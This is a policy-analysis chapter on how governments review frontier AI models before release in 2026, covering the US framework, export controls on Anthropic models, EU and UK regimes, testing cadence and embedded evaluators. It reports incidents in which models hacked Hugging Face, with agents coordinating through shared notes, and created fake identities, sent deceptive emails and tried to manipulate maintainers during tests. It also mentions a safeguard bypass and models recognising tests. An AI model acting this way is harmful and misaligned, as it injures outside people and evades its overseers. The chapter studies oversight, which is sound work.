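A government that copied a company's threshold would start too late. It needs its own triggers, with lead times based on how long its own work takes, and developers have to report test results to it well before those results reach the level at which the developers themselves must act. Triggers don't suit some dangers. Karnofsky designed if-then commitments mainly for a small number of sudden, preventable catastrophes, and thought that harms that build up through many small incidents might be better handled by noticing them and responding.

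## Reviewing a model before its release

Most of the triggers described so far depend on developers' own tests. In a pre-release review, a government body or outside evaluator examines the model before the public can use it. In 2026, the United States tried to set up such reviews in a hurry. In June alone, President Trump ordered agencies to create a voluntary review, the Commerce Department restricted two models that Anthropic had just launched, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another model.

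### Designing a review

A government can start a voluntary review without a new law, and developers may be more open with testers who cannot punish them. But a careless developer can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, says that officials may also define the covered models too narrowly or have too little time to find the risks. Making a review mandatory would not solve either of these last two problems.

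Reviewers need a version of the model without safeguards to measure its dangerous abilities, because filters can hide skills that an attacker might later unlock. They also need the version that customers will get, to test how hard those skills are to unlock. An intelligence agency knows how foreign attackers work but can publish little, while an independent evaluator can publish more but depends on the developer for access. Both become targets for spies. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), a note to clients of the law firm Jenner & Block, advises developers to insist on legal and technical protection before handing anything over.

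The length of a review determines how much the developer can fix. In a hypothetical example, testers find 30% of the remaining serious flaws each week, and each flaw takes two weeks to fix and one week to retest.

| Length of review | Flaws found | Last day to find a flaw and still fix it | Flaws fixed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 78% | Day 9 | 37% |
| 90 days | 99% | Day 69 | 97% |

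In the shorter review, the testers find most of the flaws but the developer runs out of time to repair them. A longer review delays every model, including safe ones. An agency could avoid much of that delay by keeping the review at 30 days and pausing it while a developer repairs a serious flaw. It could also test an unfinished version for dangerous abilities and use the final weeks to test the safeguards.

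Someone must also have the authority to delay a release after a bad result, and developers need to know what evidence would justify a delay. The American government had not settled either issue when it first needed to.

### From Mythos to a cancelled signing

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skill. OpenAI offered its own model for security work, GPT-5.4-Cyber, through a programme that vetted applicants. Both companies were working with federal agencies to decide who should have access, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

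The government already had a way to test such models. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in early May 2026.

The White House then drafted an executive order for a broader voluntary review. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 90 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations chosen to receive it early. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the draft. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled the signing that day, saying that he disliked parts of it and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China.

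Gizmodo reports that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had raised the industry's worries with Trump the night before. Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down, and that a voluntary system might one day become mandatory. Some reports instead blamed the chief executives who could not attend the ceremony. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders, however, had urged Trump to sign. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, found it striking that a few late calls could stop an order that already disclaimed any mandatory power.

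### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, PBS reported. The official text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has almost the same section on reviews as the draft, but with 30 days instead of 90.

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had 60 days to design a framework through which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it and help choose the trusted partners. The order also prohibits using this section to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models, a clause already in the May draft.

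In the order, the 30-day period runs until the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, which may be weeks before the public gets it. News reports often describe the period as running until public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that gave officials a single day would still be within the wording.

The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking might fall outside the order. Officials could still test it under the older agreements, which cover national security risks more generally. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, doubted that the order would change much in practice, since it mostly extended existing testing to more agencies. The Congressional Research Service noted that those agencies would have to do the work with their current funds.

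The order has no procedure for a model that does badly in the review. Ten days later, the government had to decide what to do about a model that was already public.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, which led to the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June, after learning of the researchers' report, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

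Anthropic complained that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), says that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it made the right kind of comparison, because withdrawing a model protects very little if attackers can get the same help from a weaker one.

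The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, then restricted the model three days after it. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find some bypasses, but nobody had agreed how serious a bypass had to be before the government would withdraw a model. More testing would therefore not necessarily have prevented the restriction.

The legal basis was also improvised. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two powers that the department cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other restricts exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.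 It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use cloud software remotely was not an export.

Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing the department had exceeded its authority. Mayer Brown suggests that officials could later publish a control with technical criteria that apply to every developer, which would be more predictable than letters to individual companies.

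On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

The intervention produced a better filter in 18 days. But the new filter blocks harmless coding requests more often, and the controls had cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 to defend their systems. A government that restricts a model because of cyberattacks should first check whether defenders can keep access.

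### Holding back GPT-5.6

While the controls were still in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the government's first request to an American company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June and gave about 20 partners access to it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

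OpenAI agreed to the request but said this should not become the normal way to release models, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users. General release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

The June order had envisaged early access for trusted partners, so the staged release of GPT-5.6 was closer to the plan than the export controls were. The government also made its request before launch, so no customer lost a model already in use. But the framework did not exist yet, and officials had published no criteria for choosing partners or ending the preview. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but the request came less than two weeks after the government had forced a rival's newest models offline, which must have made refusing harder.

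### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies present accepted the arrangement. The White House did not publish the framework.

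People briefed on the meetings described some of the framework's contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term. Officials from several parts of the administration run the review and encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

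Testing a nearly finished model gives a more accurate picture of what customers will receive, but it leaves little time for repairs, as the earlier example showed. If the developer has already announced a launch date, officials who find a serious flaw on day 25 must either accept it or persuade the company to postpone the launch.

The framework excludes open-weight models. It could have invited American companies to submit their open models before publishing them, when a warning would still be useful, although a voluntary American review could hardly have bound Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Nolan reports that some of those American companies fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

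People who disagree about how much to regulate AI have objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer, who wants few restrictions, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Representative Lori Trahan is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian agency in charge. Chris McGuire, a foreign policy researcher, called the decision "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

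The reasons for keeping cyber tests secret do not explain why the government also withheld the rest of the framework. The June order classifies the testing process but not the framework. A White House official called the framework unclassified but declined to release it.

### How the American review has worked since August

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith". Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether officials have followed the framework for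 any particular model.

The first major test after August was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyberattacks, meaning it might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing once it realised that Astra might reach that level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It then gave the model to selected organisations, and paying customers were due to get access within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest cyber abilities.

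A head start of a few days is too short for most organisations to repair their systems. The lasting restriction on Astra's strongest abilities probably gives them more protection, if the safeguards on the public version hold. Axios attributes the slower release to OpenAI's own safety framework. Astra's launch is therefore good evidence that a company can delay a model under its own rules, but it does little to show what the government's framework adds.

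### Duties in Europe and agreements in Britain

The EU makes developers responsible for assessing their models. Developers must complete the full assessment that the Code of Practice requires before launch, and they generally have to bring in independent evaluators. They then report to the EU AI Office but do not need its approval to launch.

The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model, and can fine a developer that refuses. In June the American government had to interpret its export law broadly to do something similar. The weakness of the European system is that the developer makes the first judgement about a product it wants to sell. The AI Office has too few staff to repeat many of the developer's tests.

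In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and cannot block a release. It has had good access so far. For example, it helped test Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them before launch.

| | US framework | EU AI Act and Code | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes, by assessing their own models | No |
| Who tests? | Officials from several agencies | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The institute's staff |
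| How long? | Up to 30 days before release to partners | No fixed period | By agreement |
| What happens after a bad result? | No published rule | The developer must reduce the risk; the Commission can seek a recall | The developer decides |

British ministers were still arguing against mandatory tests in December 2026, despite critics' objections. There are good reasons for caution. The leading developers are mostly American, and they could respond to a mandatory British test by launching their models in Britain later or not at all. An institute may also learn more if developers see it as a research partner rather than an inspector.

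Those reasons are strongest while every important developer cooperates. A voluntary system fails if a developer refuses testing, or if the American government tells companies not to share unreleased models abroad. A British law could not easily override an American ban, but it could apply to a company that wanted to sell an untested model in Britain. Parliament could keep voluntary testing as the norm and give ministers a reserve power to require a test from any developer that declined one. That would preserve most of the present goodwill, though some developers would say a request backed by such a power was no longer voluntary.

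### Harm before release

All these reviews take place near the end of development, when the developer's staff may have been using the model for months. The American framework reportedly limits staff access during the review, which is more than many proposals do, but that limit comes too late to affect this earlier use.

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, according to a conference talk that Nolan summarises. AI agents evaluating an unreleased model had struggled with their security tasks and begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partial exploits and divided the work.

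A review at the model's release would have come too late to prevent this. To catch such a danger, an agency would have to examine the developer's controls before the first risky internal use, such as giving agents hacking tasks on a system with a route to the internet. It could also require the developer to report incidents involving unreleased models within a day or two.

Reviewers can cause the same kind of harm. In July the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub, tried to manipulate maintainers of real software and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards. It said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours,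 but it could not fully explain why the models had acted outside the test.

Meta also disclosed that one of its models had broken into an outside service during a test, after a contractor's mistake gave the model internet access. Because reviewers need to remove some safeguards to see what a model can do, they should isolate the test network, watch the model in real time and give someone on duty the authority to stop it. The institute has since begun building new network controls and live monitoring.

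### Discoveries made with unreleased models

A model can also produce dangerous knowledge without escaping or reaching a customer. For example, a developer testing an unreleased model might find a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

Blocking the model's release would not remove the danger, because anyone who obtained the method could use it without the model. The developer could restrict access to the finding and warn the government, but other organisations would have to do most of the remaining work by finding and replacing the vulnerable algorithms in their own systems.

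The government might then ask the developer to pause that line of research. A pause could limit the number of people who know how to mount an attack, but it could also slow the search for other weaknesses that defenders need to fix. It would achieve little if a rival with a similar model could soon make the same discovery.

A regulator should not have to rely on every developer to volunteer discoveries that threaten widely used systems. It could require developers to report them, whether or not they plan to release the model involved. Reports would need to go through a confidential channel to a short list of recipients, since a government database of unpatched vulnerabilities would be extremely valuable to anyone who stole it.

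### Agreeing on the response in advance

Officials and developers can avoid some of June's confusion by agreeing on escalation criteria, which are the conditions that move a problem to a higher level of response. Anthropic began drafting part of such a system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after the Fable episode. It proposed scoring each bypass of a model's safeguards on four points:

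- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people can find it

Adding the scores could mislead. Suppose each of the four points gets a score from 0 to 3. A well-known, effortless trick that works for every kind of attack but gives no more help than a free model would score 0 + 3 + 3 + 3, or 9. A less well-known method that greatly improves even an expert's attacks might score 3 + 2 + 2 + 1, or 8. The second is far more dangerous. It would be better to consider the gain in ability first and use the other scores to decide how urgently to respond.

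The comparison with existing tools also needs a fixed baseline, which some developers use in their own thresholds. Without one, the same bypass will seem less serious each time public models improve. A government could compare each bypass with today's tools to see whether withdrawing one model would help, and with the tools of a fixed year to see whether society needs stronger defences.

A score is useful only if it leads to a decision. The invented plan below names the action, its deadline and the person responsible.

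| Finding | Response | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bypass gives no more help than public tools | The developer records it and fixes it within 30 days | Developer | When the developer logs the repair |
| A bypass unlocks one new harmful ability | The developer tells the agency within 24 hours and adds a filter within 14 days | Agency's head of testing | After a successful retest |
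| A bypass unlocks many new harmful abilities | The developer limits the model to vetted defenders within 24 hours | Agency's director | After an independent retest, or after 14 days unless the director renews the limit |
| An unreleased model attacks an outside system | The developer stops the task, preserves the records and warns the victim at once | Developer's duty officer, then the agency's director | When the agency accepts new controls |
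| A model finds a weakness in widely used software or cryptography | The developer restricts the finding and tells a named security agency within 24 hours | Security agency | When the affected organisations have had time to repair their systems |

If Anthropic's account is right, the Fable 5 bypass belongs in the top row, and customers would have kept the model while the company repaired the filter. If the government had secret evidence that the bypass was more serious, it could have shown that evidence to an independent expert with security clearance and followed the third row. Vetted defenders would have kept access, and the restriction would have lapsed after two weeks without a new decision to extend it.

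People will still argue about which row a finding belongs in, especially in the first few hours. The plan should therefore allow a brief precautionary restriction, perhaps of 72 hours, while experts examine the evidence, and give the developer a quick appeal. Agencies and developers should also rehearse the plan with invented cases. A rehearsal before June might have revealed that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones. Officials could then have chosen a restriction the company could carry out without switching off the models for everyone.

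## Keeping risk assessments current when models are released often

A pre-release review describes one model, and it loses much of its value when the developer replaces that model. Anthropic and OpenAI now release a new flagship model or a numbered update about every two months. An agency that wants to keep its assessments current has to decide how often to test, how much earlier work it can reuse, and which changes require a new assessment from scratch.

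### How often developers release models

Any figure for release cadence (how often developers put out new models or major updates) depends on what counts as a release. The table includes new flagship models and numbered updates to them, even if only selected customers could use them. It excludes smaller, cheaper models and counts models launched together as one release. The typical interval is the time between the first and last releases listed, divided by the number of gaps between releases.

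| Developer and year | Releases counted | Number | Typical interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Opus 4 (May), Opus 4.1 (August), Sonnet 4.5 (September), Opus 4.5 (November) | 5 | 10 weeks |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Opus 4.6 (February), Mythos Preview (April), Opus 4.7 (April), Mythos 5 (June), Mythos 5.1 (September), Opus 5.5 (September), Mythos 5.2 (November) | At least 7 | 7 weeks |
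| OpenAI, 2025 | GPT-4.5 (February), o3 (April), GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.1 (November), GPT-5.2 (December) | 5 | 10 weeks |
| OpenAI, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (February), GPT-5.4 (March), GPT-5.5 (April), GPT-5.6 (June), GPT-6 (September), GPT-6.2 (November) | At least 6 | 8 weeks |
| Google, 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Pro (February), 2.5 Pro (March), 3 Pro (November) | 3 | 20 weeks |

The intervals between Google's releases varied widely around the average. Its first two releases of 2025 were seven weeks apart, and the third came almost eight months after the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed three months later, in February 2026.

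A regulator concerned only with a company's strongest model has slightly more time to update its risk assessment between releases. Anthropic has released a Mythos model about every ten weeks since April 2026.

### What a short interval does to testing

Outside testers get little time with each model. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release and ran a small number of its own tests. METR based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It could not repeat all the benchmarks in that time, so it had to trust most of the scores.

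Interpreting a test can take longer than running it. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR analysed the runs. OpenAI's communications and legal teams then had to approve what METR published.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which evaluates AI models, points out that many risks depend on the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use a model. Testing the finished model does not reveal how good those controls are. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to place its own evaluators inside companies, but the argument is supported by the Hugging Face attack, which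 began with an unreleased model. Models also often recognise when they are being tested, which weakens the results however long the testers have.

A careful assessment can take so long that it describes a model the developer has already replaced. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered the four weeks to 16 March, and METR published it on 19 May 2026. In the nine weeks between those dates, Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

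METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report also lagged behind new releases. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed in May but thought the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded largely by evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. The conclusion was better supported by then but less useful, because customers already had access to Mythos Preview. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that neither the report nor the review applied to that model.

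Tests also become less informative as models improve. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by August 2026, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. If a replacement test takes six months to build and a new model is released every 60 days, three more models will be out by the time the test is ready. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that get new questions every month or generate them as the test runs, along with private question sets under strict access controls. These cost more to maintain, and scores from different months become harder to compare.

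New kinds of model can fail in ways that existing tests don't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. Staff saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests. Pausing would have been harder for a company racing to launch its next model.

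Evidence that competition shortens testing is mostly indirect. Anthropic and OpenAI released Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day in February, which suggests that they watch each other's schedules but does not show that either cut its tests short. In September, leaders of frontier companies called for "pacing the frontier", with outside evaluators inside the companies as a first step, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). However, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra for more testing, and Anthropic postponed a training run in November. Companies do not always give in to competitive pressure, but a regulator should not count on them to resist it when they release models every two months.

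### Small updates that add up

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as "a step function better than GPT-5.5", and he thought the description accurate. An agency that gave full reviews only when the version number reached a new whole number would not have fully reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol.

Comparing each model only with the one before it can also miss large gains that build up over several small updates. Suppose a rule requires a full assessment when a model scores at least 50% higher than its predecessor, on a scale where doubling the score means doubling the ability. If a developer releases four updates, each scoring 20% higher than the model before it, none triggers the rule, but the fourth is about 2.07 times (1.2⁴) as capable as the last model the agency fully assessed.

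The agency can close this gap by comparing each update with the last fully assessed model. The first update is then 20% above the baseline, the second 44% and the third 73%, so the third gets a full assessment. When the tests change, the agency must run the old model on the new tests to compare it with the update, so it must keep the old model available.

### The reviewer's workload

A formula from the study of queues, known as Little's law, shows how many reviews an agency will have in progress on average:

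**Reviews in progress = reviews started per year × length of a review in years**

Suppose five developers each release six models a year and the agency reviews every model, so it starts 30 reviews a year. If each review takes 30 days, an average of about 2.5 are in progress at once (30 × 30/365). If each takes 90 days, the average is 7.4. The table shows how the workload changes when the five developers release models more or less often.

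| Releases per developer each year | 30-day reviews | 60-day reviews | 90-day reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 9.9 |
| 12 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 14.8 |

The American framework allows at most 30 days for review before a model is released to partners. If a developer's next model arrives 60 days after the last, a 30-day review takes up half the interval. A 90-day review would still be running when the next model arrived, so the agency would have to review two of the company's models at once or abandon one review.

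An agency that staffs for its average workload will often be short of people. If releases came at random, five or more 30-day reviews would overlap about 10% of the time. Rivals tend to release at similar times, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in February and November, so the real peaks would probably be higher. If each review needs six specialists, the average workload requires 15 people for 30-day reviews and 44 for 90-day reviews. Five simultaneous 30-day reviews would require 30 people, which is most of the EU's evaluation unit.

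METR's deep assessment at Anthropic in autumn 2026 took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. That is 27.5 person-weeks to study one question at one company. Giving all 30 releases that much attention would take 825 person-weeks a year, or about 19 people working 44 weeks each. Doing so for all four dangers that the EU Code always covers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation) would take 75 people. Few agencies could hire that many specialists, so most will have to ration full reviews.

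### Reusing earlier results

The simplest way to reduce the work is to reuse earlier work that is still valid. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lets developers carry over any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate to the model's risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes a section on "similarly safe or safer models".

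In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its models, Anthropic assessed Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and argued that the conclusions would also hold for future models within a stated scope (METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025)). Setting the scope in advance is safer than arguing just before a launch that the new model is similar to those already assessed, because by then the company has an incentive to find them similar.

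A developer can also concentrate on its strongest models and cover the rest briefly. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has nearly 60 pages on misalignment, mainly in Mythos 5 and a stronger unreleased model, Model 2. Its section on the company's other models is about one page long. This makes sense when more capable models are more dangerous, but a weaker model with more users or worse safeguards could still do more harm.

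Reusing earlier findings also repeats their mistakes. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers, or automated safety filters. According to the commentary on that report, the gap had gone unnoticed for eleven months and led the company to revise an earlier judgement about chemical and biological risks. Anthropic launched several models in that time, and reusing the finding that the filters worked would have repeated the error for each one. An agency should therefore recheck some reused findings at random, even when nothing seems to have changed.

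An invented example shows how much work an agency could save by reusing earlier assessments. Each of the five developers still releases six models a year, but the agency gives a full 30-day review to only two of each developer's models. It spends five days on each of the other four, checking that they are close enough to a model it has already examined. Review time per developer falls from 180 days a year to 80, and the average number of reviews in progress falls from 2.5 to 1.1.

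The agency could use the time it saves to make its full reviews more thorough. If each full review took 90 days and each check took five, it would have 2.7 reviews in progress on average, only slightly more than if it spent 30 days on every model. However, if the short check wrongly cleared one model in ten, two models a year would miss a full review they needed. Reuse is therefore worthwhile only if the check is reliable, which the agency can measure by occasionally giving a full review to a model that passed.

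### Updates and yearly assessments in the EU

The EU Code requires reviews both on a schedule and in response to events. Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. It must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. In either case, Measure 1.2 requires a new full assessment, though the developer can reuse the parts that are still valid.

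Under Measure 1.3, the developer must also assess its safety framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate or has not been followed. Possible reasons include a change in how the developer trains models, a safeguard that is becoming less effective, and a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, including a competitor's.

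The assessment has to consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. At six releases a year, it has to cover six models that do not exist yet. At the growth rates estimated earlier, the best model's time horizon could be about 3 to 15 times as long by the end of the year. A framework that works only at the lower end of that range needs changing before the year begins.

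A yearly assessment takes few resources and makes someone consider risks beyond the next launch. But Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI that transforms society arrives in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators continuously and deciding in advance which results would trigger a reassessment, such as AI finishing software projects that take people several weeks. The Code's provision for earlier assessments partly addresses this concern, but the developer usually decides whether there are reasonable grounds for one, and a company in a hurry may not look for them.

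### Periodic risk reports

Anthropic publishes a company-wide risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The reports are not tied to model launches, so they can cover internal models and weaknesses that several models share. The August report revealed Model 2 and the classifier gap. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he was sceptical of such reports at first but changed his mind because they disclosed so much that Anthropic could have kept to itself.

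Such a report takes a long time to write, read and check. The August one, which Anthropic published on the 14th, is 186 pages long and assesses models as of 15 July. METR's two reviews followed on 20 October and 5 November, 97 and 113 days after that cut-off date. In the meantime, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

METR's November review was a good test of whether outsiders can rely on these reports. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high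 than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but the wording mattered because the company's policy required action at a doubling. News coverage repeated the public version. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

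The public wording stood for 12 weeks before METR published its review, longer than Anthropic's typical interval between releases. Estimates of the pace of progress were also changing quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate in the Opus 5.5 safety document was at least 1.5 times the earlier rate, while METR's estimate six weeks later was about 1.9 times. Part of that rise came from adding newer unreleased models to the data, which an outsider who followed only public releases would have missed.

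Periodic reports are still worth requiring, because METR could check a specific claim only after Anthropic had made one. A regulator could make the reports more informative by asking for ranges instead of statements that a figure is above or below a threshold. It could also require a short update, perhaps two pages, whenever a new model or measurement changes a main conclusion.

The reviewer's access also affects which faults a review finds. A reviewer who sees only the finished report can find faults in its argument but will usually miss faults in its evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the October review, was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. For the November review, METR also had extensive private data from its work inside the company.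 The two reviews covered different sections, so comparing them can't show the effect of access alone.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who already works inside a company can build on what they know from earlier launches. METR's staff had this kind of access at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training measurements, and they could ask researchers to explain them. They also learned when each model had become available to most employees, so they could place models the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

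This access had limits. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR drew its own conclusions, but acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions made readers rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". A government agency does not compete with AI developers, so it could reduce this problem by reading the unredacted version in confidence.

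On 16 November, OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as "embedded assessors" (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The published terms of two of the projects differ considerably.

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, and will follow models through training, testing and internal use (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
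- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. It takes no payment. Its staff can study at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

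In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the projects are very narrow, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that nobody can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

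Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's voluntary programme but considers it well short of what Altman promised. That seems fair. The approved list is the worst of the restrictions, because an employee with a serious concern is unlikely to raise it if the company must hear about it first.

Transluce's publication rule also limits how current its public findings can be. The project is shorter than the typical interval between OpenAI's releases, and the public report can cover only models already on the market. OpenAI may well have replaced some of them by the time the report appears. The rule would do less harm if it ended when OpenAI released the internal model, because Transluce could then publish its findings when customers needed them.

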